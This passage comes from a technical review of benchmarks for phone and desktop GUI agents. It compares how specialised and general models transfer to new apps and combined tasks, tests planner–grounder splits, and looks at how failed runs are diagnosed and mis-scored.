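| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | specialised | 33.7% | 24.7% | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | specialised | 31.6% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| UI-Venus-7B | specialised | 25.1% | 22.5% | 32.8% | 21.9% |
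| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | general, open | 38.4% | 25.3% | 40.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | general, open | 21.7% | 18.5% | 35.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | general, open | 20.7% | 17.7% | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general, closed | 81.1% | 52.1% | 79.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | general, closed | 60.4% | 41.8% | 66.6% | 47.8% |

On familiar tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 29.0 points when the app changed, more than any other model. UI-Voyager lost 25.3, GPT-5.1 lost 18.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.0. But Qwen3-VL-8B started at 20.7%, so it had few points to lose, and the tasks it did finish are probably easy in any app. UI-Voyager lost the largest share of its starting score, 47%, compared with 36% for Gemini and 14% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

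The shares are much more alike when we compare whole groups, each of which lost 30–32% of its score. Averaged over familiar and new tasks, the specialised models fell from 34.6% to 23.6%, the open general models from 29.6% to 20.2%, and the closed general models from 71.8% to 50.2%. If fine-tuning usually made models dependent on the apps they trained on, the specialised group should have lost a larger share than the others.

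Such an effect may appear on AndroidWorld's own tasks, where the specialised models lost 34% and the open general models 24%. On the new tasks, the specialised models lost less, 30% against 38%. One group has only five models and the other three, so neither difference is strong evidence.

For someone choosing an agent, the completion rate in new apps matters more than how far it dropped from familiar apps. Gemini completed 52.1% of familiar tasks in new apps, nearly twice as many as the best specialised model.

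### Comparing two specialised models with their starting points

Group averages can also hide models that overfit badly. Two of the specialised models come from the same general family, Qwen3-VL, which allows a closer comparison. MAI-UI-8B started from Qwen3-VL-8B (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *MAI-UI Technical Report*), and AnyAppBench includes both. UI-Voyager started from Qwen3-VL-4B (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *UI-Voyager*), which AnyAppBench doesn't include, so Qwen3-VL-8B has to stand in for it. The 4B and 8B models have similar scores on AndroidWorld, at 45.3% and 47.6%.

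The table gives each specialised model's score minus Qwen3-VL-8B's, in percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B was tested on the same apps, so subtracting its score removes much of the effect of some apps being harder than others.

| Model and categories | Familiar task, familiar app | Familiar task, new app | New task, familiar app | New task, new app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-8B, all ten | 22 | 11 | 18 | 13 |
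| MAI-UI-8B, five only | 33 | 17 | 28 | 20 |
| UI-Voyager-4B, all ten | 33 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| UI-Voyager-4B, five only | 30 | 4 | 11 | −12 |

As a check, the "five only" rows average the published results for text messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks, with equal weight for each app. This check is useful because averages of the per-app results don't match the paper's overall table, and because the paper's two lists of tasks from AndroidWorld disagree in four of the other five categories.

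When both the task and the app are new, MAI-UI keeps about 60% of its lead, whether we count all ten categories or only the five. Most of its gain from fine-tuning therefore carries over. UI-Voyager's lead almost vanishes across all ten categories and becomes a deficit in the five. Its lead also shrinks sharply when only the app or only the task changes. UI-Voyager seems to have learned AndroidWorld's tasks in AndroidWorld's apps, without gaining much skill at other tasks or in other apps.

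This is strong evidence of poor transfer, but it doesn't establish that fine-tuning made UI-Voyager worse than its base model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The 12-point deficit against the 8B model would mean that fine-tuning did harm if the 4B model could match the 8B model on new tasks in new apps, but it may well score lower. Running the 4B model on AnyAppBench would settle the question.

An AndroidWorld leaderboard would rank the two specialised models in the wrong order for anyone using other apps. Lin and colleagues report that UI-Voyager scores 81.0% on AndroidWorld, above the 80.0% reported for people, while MAI-UI-8B scores 70.7%. On new tasks in new apps, MAI-UI-8B scores 28.7% and UI-Voyager 19.1%.

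The test software also affects the scores. UI-Voyager, MAI-UI and Qwen3-VL-8B all score 27 or 28 points lower on AnyAppBench's familiar tasks in familiar apps than on AndroidWorld itself. AndroidWorld has special commands for opening an app and giving an answer, while in AnyAppBench models must do everything with six basic actions. Lin and colleagues warn that a model trained with a limited set of actions may do worse with a different set. That could explain part of the drop shared by all three models, but not UI-Voyager's further drop between apps, because the six actions stay the same throughout AnyAppBench.

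### What the two models practised

UI-Voyager's developers generated more than 7,000 training tasks from AndroidWorld by changing the phone's starting state and details such as dates, quantities and file names. They then fine-tuned the model on its successful attempts at these tasks. Its success rate rose from 37% to 73% in three rounds.

In a further stage, the researchers compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, looked for a screen where the two attempts took different actions, and trained the model to take the successful action there. In a task that involves moving an X through a maze, the failed attempt pressed "Right" into a wall, and the successful one pressed "Down" from the same position. This stage brought the score to 81.0%, while two standard RL methods levelled off at about 76%.

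Lin and colleagues used new tasks in every round to prevent overfitting, but these were variations on AndroidWorld's own tasks. Changing the date in a task, for example, stops the model from memorising the old date but does not prepare it for another calendar app.

MAI-UI was trained more widely, with over 35 apps in its RL stage, including system tools, a shopping app and a workplace chat app. Its earlier training drew on app manuals, expert-written tasks and public datasets. Zhou and colleagues argue that agents trained on fixed recordings often overfit to particular interface patterns, and propose practice in live apps as the remedy. But UI-Voyager also learned from its own attempts in working apps, which suggests that live practice alone may not be enough. The variety of apps and tasks probably matters more, although the two models also differ in size, data and training method.

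Tran and colleagues point out that the training data of closed and GUI-trained models is generally unknown, a caveat that applies to MAI-UI's result and most of the table. If MAI-UI's 35 apps include some of AnyAppBench's "new" ones, the 60% overstates how well its skills transfer. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) describes another benchmark, AndroidWorld-Generalization, that separates new details, new tasks and new apps. UI-Voyager's training tasks differed from the originals only in their details. AndroidWorld-Generalization's developers also found that practice in a new app can improve an agent's results there.

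AnyAppBench also leaves out the latest specialised models, such as Qwen-UI-Agent, which the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes as a continuation of MAI-UI. On MobileWorld's GUI-only tasks, *Trace2World* (2026) lists MAI-UI-8B at 27.5%, against 82.1% for Qwen-UI-Agent. However, Qwen-UI-Agent had been trained in that benchmark's apps.

Testing agents on newly made apps is one way to deal with not knowing what they were trained on. In *ScaleWoB* (2026), a benchmark of synthesised apps, every agent scored between 64.2% and 71.6% on AndroidWorld, but the best, ByteDance's Seed 1.8, finished only 42.5% of the tasks in the new apps. The specialised GUI-Owl-1.5 finished 9.2%. Unfamiliar interfaces may not explain the whole drop, because the tasks also changed, and many require the agent to report information back, which GUI agents do poorly. The results do show that AndroidWorld scores are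 a poor measure of the differences between these agents.

### From single subtasks to whole tasks

An agent may operate an unfamiliar app well and still fail when a task has several parts. Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*, tested whether agents that can do each part can also do the whole. Their benchmark, UI-NEXUS, has 100 task templates in 50 apps, and the shortest correct route averages 14 steps. It combines subtasks in three ways:

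- **Simple concatenation** joins subtasks that don't depend on each other, such as turning on Wi-Fi and then starting a timer.
- **Context transition** makes one subtask depend on the result of another, such as finding an address and then sending it to a friend.
- **Deep dive** also requires reasoning about the result, such as adding up expenses before reporting the total.

For their main comparison, Guo and colleagues split tasks of the first two kinds into subtasks by hand. In one condition, agents received the whole instruction. In a second condition, they received one subtask at a time, along with any information they needed from earlier subtasks.

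| Agent | Kind | Whole instruction | One subtask at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | framework using GPT-4o | 57% | 80% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | framework using GPT-4o | 34% | 46% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | framework using GPT-4o | 31% | 46% |
| UI-TARS-7B | specialised | 11% | 60% |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | specialised | 3% | 6% |

The percentages fit a set of 35 tasks, so UI-TARS went from about four successes to 21 when the tasks were split into subtasks for it. It could operate the apps well enough for most of the tasks, and with this help it overtook two of the GPT-4o frameworks. The results appear to count whole tasks in both conditions, so a task given one subtask at a time still succeeded only if every subtask did. The 49-point gap therefore reflects UI-TARS's trouble keeping track of the whole task, not just the usual build-up of small errors over a longer one.

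We can't tell whether fine-tuning caused this, because Guo and colleagues, like Song and colleagues, didn't test the general model from which UI-TARS and OS-Atlas-Pro started. That model might also lose track. In addition, UI-TARS received only the five most recent screenshots, whereas M3A reflects on its progress as it works. OS-Atlas-Pro failed in both conditions, often because it didn't detect that a subtask was complete. Im and colleagues found that other fine-tuned models were similarly weak at declaring tasks finished.

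### A scheduler for the subtasks

Guo and colleagues then automated the splitting with a system called AGENT-NEXUS. GPT-4o acts as a scheduler, choosing the next subtask and passing it to one of three components. A navigator (M3A or UI-TARS) operates the phone, an analyst (also GPT-4o) reads and reasons about the screen, and a simple tool returns to the home screen. The system stores the result of each subtask and revises the plan before choosing the next one.

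Suppose a user wants to check for a clash before answering an invitation. The scheduler first has the navigator open the message and the analyst record the date. It then sends the navigator to the calendar, and writes the instruction for the reply only after finding out whether the date is free. UI-TARS doesn't have to keep track of the invitation while it is working in the calendar.

On the 50 tasks in local apps, the scheduler raised UI-TARS from 6% to 46% and M3A from 50% to 74%. It also raised UI-TARS from 8% to 28% in English online services and from 8% to 32% in Chinese ones. On the tasks the researchers split by hand, the scheduler recovered 88% of the gap for M3A and a reported 76% for UI-TARS. The UI-TARS figure is doubtful, because the paper gives 50% and 73% for the two kinds of task but 49% overall, and an average of the two can't be below 50%.

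With the scheduler, UI-TARS nearly matched M3A alone at about a sixth of the cost per step, and UI-TARS needed no further training. It may therefore have considerable usable skill despite its near-zero scores on tasks across several apps, including those in ColorBench. A leaderboard records the same failure whether a model can't operate the apps or can't keep track of several subtasks.

### Later tests of combined tasks

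Web agents had this difficulty before phone agents did. *CompoWorld* (2026) cites CompWoB, an earlier benchmark of combined web tasks, where agents that succeeded at basic tasks didn't reliably succeed at combinations of them. Tian and colleagues also found that agents with good AndroidWorld scores did much worse when the tasks were made longer.

*JarvisGUI* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines tasks across an Android phone and computers running Windows and Ubuntu. One kind of task requires an agent to move a file from one device to another and then work on it there. In the main experiments, a general model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, did all the planning, and one of six other models, five of them specialised, placed the clicks. The systems finished 29–42% of single tasks but only 1–8% of combined ones. On single-device tasks with four or more subtasks, success was close to zero.

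Fine-tuning the planner can't have caused the collapse in these results, because all six systems used the same general model as their planner. The general model among the six also did no better than most of the specialised ones, completing 4.0% of combined tasks against a range of 1.3% to 8.0%.

Compounding failures on single subtasks may explain most of the collapse. The combined tasks average about three subtasks, and a system that completes 40% of subtasks would complete three in a row 0.4³ of the time, or 6.4%, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues measured. Their result therefore differs from the one for UI-TARS in UI-NEXUS, where splitting the same tasks by hand raised success more than fivefold. A fall from single to combined tasks points to a separate planning or memory problem only if it is larger than single-task failures alone would produce.

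The success rates of general models fall similarly without any specialised training. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a desktop benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash finished 35.9% of the simplest tasks and 16.7% of those that required conditional decisions across several programs. *Trace2World* reports that the general model Qwen3.5-9B, before further training, completed 27.3% of MobileWorld tasks in one app and 13.2% of those across apps. A model's success rate can therefore halve on combined tasks even before GUI fine-tuning. To attribute the drop to fine-tuning, researchers would have to show that the gap widens after training.

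## Tests that replace the part that locates controls

Many frameworks use one model to plan and another, the grounder, to decide where to click. Researchers can replace the grounder while keeping the planner, prompts, available actions and step limit the same, to isolate its effect on task success.

The value of a better grounder depends on the planner. Suppose each step requires both a correct decision, which has probability *q*, and a correctly placed click, which has probability *g*. If steps are independent and nothing repairs an error, a 13-step task succeeds with probability (*gq*)¹³. Raising *g* from 90% to 97% multiplies the success rate by about 2.65 for any planner. Success rises from 13% to 35% with a planner that decides correctly 95% of the time, but only from 1.4% to 3.7% with one that is right 80% of the time. Swapping the grounder therefore measures how much better grounding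 helps one particular system. It can't show whether fine-tuning harms planning, because the planner doesn't change.

### o3 with and without a specialised grounder

In the official OSWorld-Verified results on Yutori's leaderboard, the general model o3 alone finished 23.0% of the tasks with a limit of 100 steps. Under the same limit, it finished 51.0% in a framework with the specialised grounder Jedi-7B and 53.1% in one with another grounder, GTA1. *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Jedi-7B as a version of the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned on 4 million examples. Adding a small model fine-tuned for GUIs thus more than doubled the success rate of a much stronger general model.

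Jedi helped even more under a 15-step limit, raising o3's score from 9.1% to 42.4%, well above what o3 alone scored in 100 steps. This suggests another reason why o3 alone gained 14 points from extra steps. It probably used many of them to retry clicks that had missed.

Neither comparison changes the grounder alone. The GTA1 system could also write code, while o3 alone and the Jedi system could not. The benchmark's maintainers ran every entry "under unified settings and environment", according to *OSWorld*, but a framework has its own prompts and way of organising each step, which may account for some of Jedi's 28-point gain. The results also don't show which grounder is better, since Jedi led by two points at 50 steps and GTA1 by two at 100.

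Most OSWorld tasks also need fewer than ten actions, according to an analysis that Epoch AI cites, so the o3 results are weaker evidence of performance on tasks that require a lot of planning and memory.

### GPT-4o as the planner

*MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same division of labour on 719 single-app tasks across five platforms. The planner was GPT-4o, which hit the right control only 2.9% of the time in a separate grounding test, compared with 65.7% for the specialised grounder UGround and 64.3% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The table shows success rates with a limit of 50 steps.

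| System | Windows | macOS | Linux | Android | Web | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 3.5% | 2.9% | 11.6% | 21.6% | 3.2% | 9.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 15.9% | 11.4% | 29.8% | 31.6% | 14.2% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 20.7% | 5.7% | 19.5% | 47.4% | 26.5% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 26.2% | 8.6% | 22.9% | 42.2% | 25.8% | 26.6% |

Letting UI-TARS place GPT-4o's clicks added 17 points, while letting GPT-4o plan for UI-TARS added less than 4. Wang and colleagues concluded that grounding is "the primary performance bottleneck". But the two changes are not comparable in size, because the first replaced a grounder that almost never worked with one that usually did, while the second replaced one working planner with another. Planning would have looked like the bottleneck if the researchers had started with a planner that was right 3% of the time.

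UI-TARS did better on Windows, Android and the web when GPT-4o planned for it, but worse on Linux, where it finished 22.9% of the tasks instead of 29.8%. The Linux tasks come from OSWorld, which UI-TARS's developers treated as a major target. UI-TARS may therefore have learned to plan well for that kind of task without learning to plan equally well elsewhere, even though its clicking was useful on other platforms. That would mean its planning transferred poorly, but not necessarily that training made its planning worse elsewhere, since the researchers didn't test the model UI-TARS started from.

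The grounder added less when tasks involved several apps. On 248 such tasks, GPT-4o finished 3.7% alone, 4.3% with UGround and 8.8% with UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The larger UI-TARS-72B finished 8.0% alone, but that figure counts 47 web tasks as failures. The researchers didn't run it on those tasks because UI-TARS has no command for switching browser tabs. On the other 201 tasks, UI-TARS-72B alone and GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B each finished just under 10%. Wang and colleagues attribute most failures across apps to weak memory and missing actions, which a better grounder cannot fix.

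### Training only the grounder

In October 2026, Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues reported a more tightly controlled test in *DeskForge*. They fine-tuned four small models to place clicks, then compared each with its version before fine-tuning. The planner stayed the same throughout, so only the grounder's weights differed within each pair.

The training data came from software that opens real Linux apps in overlapping windows, varies their content, theme and screen resolution, clicks on controls and records what happens. It produced 1.2 million annotated screenshots from 19 apps. A vision-language model used the screens before and after each recorded click to write an instruction that the click would fulfil, such as "Switch the file manager to list view". The researchers trained on 200,000 examples, each with one screenshot, one instruction and one target, so no example showed a whole task.

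The models were tested on apps, themes and resolutions absent from training, on five external grounding benchmarks, and on two sets of long browser tasks. Each table entry gives the result before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Kind | Clicks in held-out apps | Clicks in outside benchmarks, mean | WebArena-Infinity, of 119 tasks | OpenApps, of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | general | 14.2% → 84.5% | 18.8% → 43.7% | 5 → 40 | 2 → 12 |
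| UI-R1-3B | specialised | 35.6% → 83.8% | 39.9% → 47.1% | 30 → 37 | 7 → 12 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | general | 61.5% → 83.8% | 46.1% → 47.6% | 37 → 44 | 4 → 11 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | general | 76.1% → 87.5% | 48.1% → 59.8% | 31 → 50 | 3 → 15 |

On DeskForge's own desktops, almost all the learning carried over to new apps. Each model's gain in the three held-out apps was within 2.4 points of its gain on new screens from familiar apps. This transfer was fairly easy, because the held-out apps ran on the same Linux system and under many of the same themes.

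Gains on the outside benchmarks varied much more. Qwen3.5 gained over 11 points, about as much as on the DeskForge tests. InternVL, trained on the same examples, gained 23 points on average across DeskForge's held-out conditions but only 1.5 on the outside benchmarks. How well grounding transfers therefore depends on the starting model as well as the data. None of the four models did worse on any outside benchmark. Gemma's very large gain may come partly from learning to answer in the required format, since invalid answers were scored as wrong.

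For the long tasks, Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with 27 billion parameters, chose each action, described the target in words and kept notes on what it had seen. Success rose with training in all eight comparisons. If training had made no difference, all eight would rise by chance about once in 256 times. The individual rises of five or seven tasks are weaker evidence, because Qwen's output varies between runs and the paper gives only one count per system.

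Gurbuz and colleagues also show pairs of runs in which the old and new grounders received the same screenshot and description but clicked in different places. In some, the old grounder's miss left the run stuck on an unresponsive control. In others, its miss deleted a neighbouring item, led the planner to enter a value in the wrong field, or hit Cancel and discarded a form. These are selected examples, but they show how a small grounding error can set a long task back by much more than one step.

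Training a separate grounder also keeps GUI fine-tuning from damaging the planner's ability to plan, because the planner itself isn't trained. But the planner's existing weaknesses remain. Even with the best grounder, the system failed 85 of the 100 OpenApps tasks. It is unclear from the swap how many of those failures came from planning, because the improved grounders still miss some controls.

### When better grounding scores don't help

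In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the grounder with the highest benchmark score was not the best partner for GPT-5.4, although it should have been if grounding were the main limit. They had GPT-5.4 write an instruction for each step in OSWorld and let four models, including GPT-5.4 itself, work out where to act. Each run had a limit of 30 actions.

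| Grounder | ScreenSpot-Pro | CUActSpot | OSWorld, with GPT-5.4 planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 71.1% | 15.4% | 37.7% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 65.8% | 15.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 63.6% | 44.1% |
| Phi-Ground-Any-4B | 26.3% | 44.4% | 42.4% |

The two models with the best ScreenSpot-Pro scores had the worst results on whole tasks. Each ScreenSpot-Pro question requires one click on a small target in a high-resolution screenshot of professional software. Many questions also test knowledge of the software. To click on the dodge tool in Photoshop, for example, a model has to recognise its icon. A high score can therefore come from training on the programs in the benchmark, and it doesn't measure actions such as dragging.

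Zhang and colleagues built CUActSpot to cover such actions. Its 206 hand-made tests include selecting a span of text, dragging the corner of a table cell and tracing an object in a photograph. In the table, the two models with high CUActSpot scores also did better on OSWorld. But four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the same researchers made both CUActSpot and Phi-Ground-Any. They caution against treating CUActSpot and OSWorld as substitutes for each other.

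Zhang and colleagues also compared scores on ScreenSpot-Pro with those on UI-Vision, another test of clicking in desktop software. Many recent specialised models score over 20 points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro, which is older and better known, even though UI-Vision's screens have lower resolution. The gap is 34 points for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B but only 7 for GPT-5.4. It is 10 to 18 points for UGround and OS-Atlas, which came out before ScreenSpot-Pro. This looks like tuning to a popular benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the gap isn't direct evidence of overfitting. The two benchmarks cover different software and differ in design, and the models have different training data.

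The ratios of ScreenSpot-Pro to UI-Vision scores support their caution. UGround-7B scored 31.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 12.9% on UI-Vision, a ratio of 2.4, and its developers could not have tuned it to ScreenSpot-Pro, which didn't exist yet. GUI-Owl's ratio is 1.9. Wu and colleagues give scores of 28.8% and 14.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 51.9% and 26.1% for InfiGUI-G1, a specialised model built on it, so both ratios are about 2. Specialisation nearly doubled both scores, which widened the gap in points but barely changed the ratio.

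A small gap between benchmarks can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues' grounder, ReLaViS, scored 56.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 49.7% on UI-Vision, the same 6.6-point gap as GPT-5.4. But the researchers count UI-Vision as in-domain for their training data, and ReLaViS improved most over its starting point on that benchmark. They didn't test ReLaViS on whole tasks.

A before-and-after experiment gives better evidence that narrow training does harm. Zhang and colleagues trained Phi-Ground-Any further on clicks in common software. Its score rose from 26.3% to 41.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 15.8% to 29.7% on UI-Vision, so the gap between the two hardly changed. Some of the training software may also appear in both benchmarks. Its CUActSpot score fell from 44.4% to 36.5%, more than the roughly three points by which scores normally vary during training. Its score on ordinary controls rose from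 44.7% to 52.6%, but its scores for text and for photographs fell by more than 40%. Training on clicks alone apparently weakened its ability to do other things. The researchers report no OSWorld result for this version, so the effect on whole tasks is unknown.

### Hybrid systems in unfamiliar apps

In AnyAppBench, Tran and colleagues gave agents the same task in different apps. Two of the systems they tested were hybrids, in which a closed general model planned and the specialised UI-Venus-Ground-72B placed the clicks. They also tested each planner alone.

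| System | Familiar task, familiar app | Familiar task, new app | New task, familiar app | New task, new app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 81.1% | 52.1% | 79.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with grounder | 73.8% | 61.0% | 82.0% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 60.4% | 41.8% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.1 with grounder | 66.2% | 50.6% | 70.4% | 48.6% |

The hybrids still lost 13 to 27 points when the app changed. On familiar tasks, the grounder cut Gemini's loss from 29 points to 13, but on new tasks the loss grew from 20 points to 27. GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern more weakly. Averaged over both kinds of task, the grounder raised GPT-5.1's score by about five points in both familiar and new apps, so its loss from changing apps stayed at about 19 points. Gemini scored two points lower with the grounder in familiar apps and two points higher in new ones. These results do not consistently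 show that a specialised grounder makes a general planner more adaptable.

The test may understate what a grounder can do, because every agent received a list of the elements on the screen as well as the screenshot. The list makes it easier for a planner to find controls without a grounder.

In another test, Tran and colleagues helped with planning instead, giving five agents a list of subgoals that would suit any app. Success rose by 3.2 points in five app categories and fell by 3.5 points in the other five. Neither a specialised grounder nor a general plan closed the gap between apps. Agents probably also need to know how each app works, such as which menu holds a function or whether a new entry has to be saved.

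### Whether general models still need a specialist

In 2025, GPT-4o and o3 could often decide what to do but not where to click, and adding a 7B model specialised in locating controls (a grounder) fixed much of that. Recent general models have less need for a grounder. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 did better locating controls itself than with either of the two grounders that outscored it on ScreenSpot-Pro. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified without a separate grounder, 33 points above o3 with GTA1. Alibaba's MobileWorld team also stopped giving the leading models a grounder.

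Grounding still causes failures. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on nearly 200 work, web and game tasks on a Windows machine. In the work tasks, errors in placing actions were the main cause of failure, and the model failed far more often at complex actions such as dragging than at simple clicks. Typical specialists would not help much with complex actions, because they are trained mostly on clicks. GUI-Owl-1.5 and MAI-UI pass about 15% of the CUActSpot tests, compared with 64% for GPT-5.4. Phi-Ground-Any, which was trained on dragging and drawing, reaches 44% with only 4 billion parameters. Specialists could therefore become useful again if their training covered more kinds of action.

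Dividing the work also has a drawback, because the planner has to describe the target in words. Zhang and colleagues note that this can lose information about position and context. If a page has ten identical Edit buttons, a planner that has identified the right one may still describe it ambiguously, whereas a single model can click on it directly.

A specialist may still be worthwhile for smaller, open planners, but DeskForge doesn't show whether it is. Gurbuz and colleagues compared trained grounders with untrained ones and didn't report how Qwen3.6-27B does when it places its own clicks. Running that planner alone on the same browser tasks would show whether a trained 4B grounder improves on the planner's own clicking or only on an untrained 4B model's.

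## What failed runs show about planning and memory

A general planner can fail most long tasks even with a well-trained grounder, and its success rate doesn't show why. Researchers have to look at the failed runs to learn whether a model planned badly, forgot something or clicked in the wrong place.

Researchers analyse failed runs in three ways. People can read the record of a run and choose a cause from a list. A vision-language model acting as a "judge" can do the same job faster. A checker can divide the task into subgoals and note which ones the agent reached, which shows where the run failed but not why.

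### Two judges and two diagnoses

In AnyAppBench, Tran and colleagues used six labels for failed runs: planning, grounding, a mixture of the two, execution (such as a badly formed command), a fault in the test environment, and unknown. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 4,529 failures, and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-30B, labelled the same runs. For almost every agent, Gemini's labels were mostly planning, while Qwen's were mostly grounding and execution. The two models gave the same label in only 25.9% of cases.

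Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here chance alone would produce about 21.5% agreement, so kappa is just 0.056.

The judges could differ because the same failure can have more than one explanation. If an agent types in a new contact and leaves without saving it, it may have left saving out of its plan, or it may have tried to save and mistaken another icon for the Save button. The judges also had different evidence, since Gemini could examine every screenshot in difficult cases and Qwen received at most six.

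People labelled the causes of 559 failed runs as a reference. Gemini's labels matched the human labels in 45.1% of cases (kappa 0.28) and Qwen's in 36.4% (kappa 0.13). Merging the labels into two groups raises agreement to 75.3% for Gemini and 68.6% for Qwen, but it puts planning and grounding, the two causes that most need separating, in the same group.

Gemini's overall kappa also overstates how well its labels match human ones in the runs that Tran and colleagues use them for. All 4,529 of those runs come from five app categories, including text messages, maps and clocks. In those five, Gemini's kappa against the human labels was 0.10, compared with 0.35 in the other five. The human labels are also unreliable, because only one person labelled each run and different annotators covered different categories. The annotators blamed planning for 15% of the failures in one half of the categories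 and 45% in the other, and there is no way to tell how much of this gap comes from the apps and how much from the annotators.

AnyAppBench's labels therefore can't show whether specialised models plan worse than general ones. Under both judges, and across both kinds of agent, a modestly larger share of failures in new apps involves operating the interface. With Gemini as judge, execution errors rise from 11.3% to 18.3% of failures, and with Qwen as judge, grounding errors rise from 42.2% to 46.7%.

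### Failures that were not failures

Researchers should check that an agent failed before asking why. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model reviewed every run. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

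The verdict was wrong in 23 of the 150 runs, or 15.3% (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the scoring script rejected its answer. WebArena, for instance, failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. The other seven tasks were impossible. One OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

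The audit covered 57 OSWorld runs recorded as failures, of which eight were really successes. If that proportion held for every model, one with a measured success rate of 60% would have a corrected rate of about 66%. The audit did not check recorded successes, so this correction leaves out any runs that passed when they should have failed.

Dong and colleagues removed the wrong verdicts and five unclear cases, which left 122 real failures. They labelled each one by the earliest error that caused the run to fail.

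| Type of error | Runs | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 48 | 39.3% | repeated an action that had no effect (36), stopped too early (8), missed or botched a check (4) |
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% | went round in circles without finding another approach (20), broke the instructions (18), relied on a feature that didn't exist (5) |
| Execution | 17 | 13.9% | chose the wrong control (9), gave a tool bad arguments (6), lost earlier information (2) |
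| Other or ambiguous | 14 | 11.5% | – |

Planning and verification errors far outnumber grounding errors in these failed runs. In 56 of the 122 failures, counting both planning loops and repeated actions, the agent did much the same thing over and over. In one run, it clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

The ranking depends on how the reviewers classified ineffective repetition, though. A click that has no effect may have missed its target, which would make the first error one of grounding. If all 36 runs with ineffective repetition were moved to execution, execution would become the largest group. The two model judges agreed well on whether a failure was real (kappa 0.71) but only moderately on its cause (0.41), so the causes are less certain than the 15.3% figure.

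Lost information was the deciding cause of failure in only two runs. This is weak evidence about memory on long tasks, because most tasks in these older benchmarks are fairly short. The audit also pools results across agents, so its findings apply to computer-use agents broadly and don't separate specialised models from general ones.

### Checking subgoals instead of assigning blame

Reviewers agree much more when the question is narrower. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits 305 Linux tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, each of which depends on earlier ones. Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task going through recorded runs. For every step, they noted which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. Independent reviewers agreed closely with the annotators, with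 kappas from 0.85 on whether a subgoal was possible to 0.99 on which one the agent was pursuing.

A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 94.1% accurate at deciding whether a subgoal had been completed, compared with 95.6% for a human reviewer. It did much worse at recognising impossible subgoals and somewhat worse at recognising progress. The benchmark then used this judge to score 14 models, six of which appear below.

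| Model | Tasks completed | Possible subgoals completed | Steps that made progress | Clicks that made progress | Steps per failed subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 89.6% | 92.5% | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 85.5% | 88.0% | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 78.9% | 86.9% | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 58.0% | 54.5% | 41.9% | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32.1% | 54.9% | 80.0% | 82.7% | 12.3 |
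| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 49.7% | 39.0% | 64.3 |

Qwen3.8-27B and MiniMax M3 complete similar shares of tasks but fail in different ways. MiniMax often misses simple targets, such as the button that closes a window, and then keeps trying for a long time, averaging 201 steps per task. Qwen's steps succeed about as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it completes little more than half of the subgoals and averages only 49 steps per task. Better clicking would help MiniMax a lot but Qwen only a little. Qwen seems to get stuck or stop before the work is done, although a run that ends early also avoids harder steps that might have lowered its progress score.

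Strong models also waste steps. Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal in one task but took 59 consecutive irrelevant steps. Claude Sonnet 5 took about 40 steps on each impossible subgoal it attempted, while Opus 5 took fewer than 10. Recognising that a subgoal is impossible is part of planning, but checking only the final result would not reveal this difference between the models.

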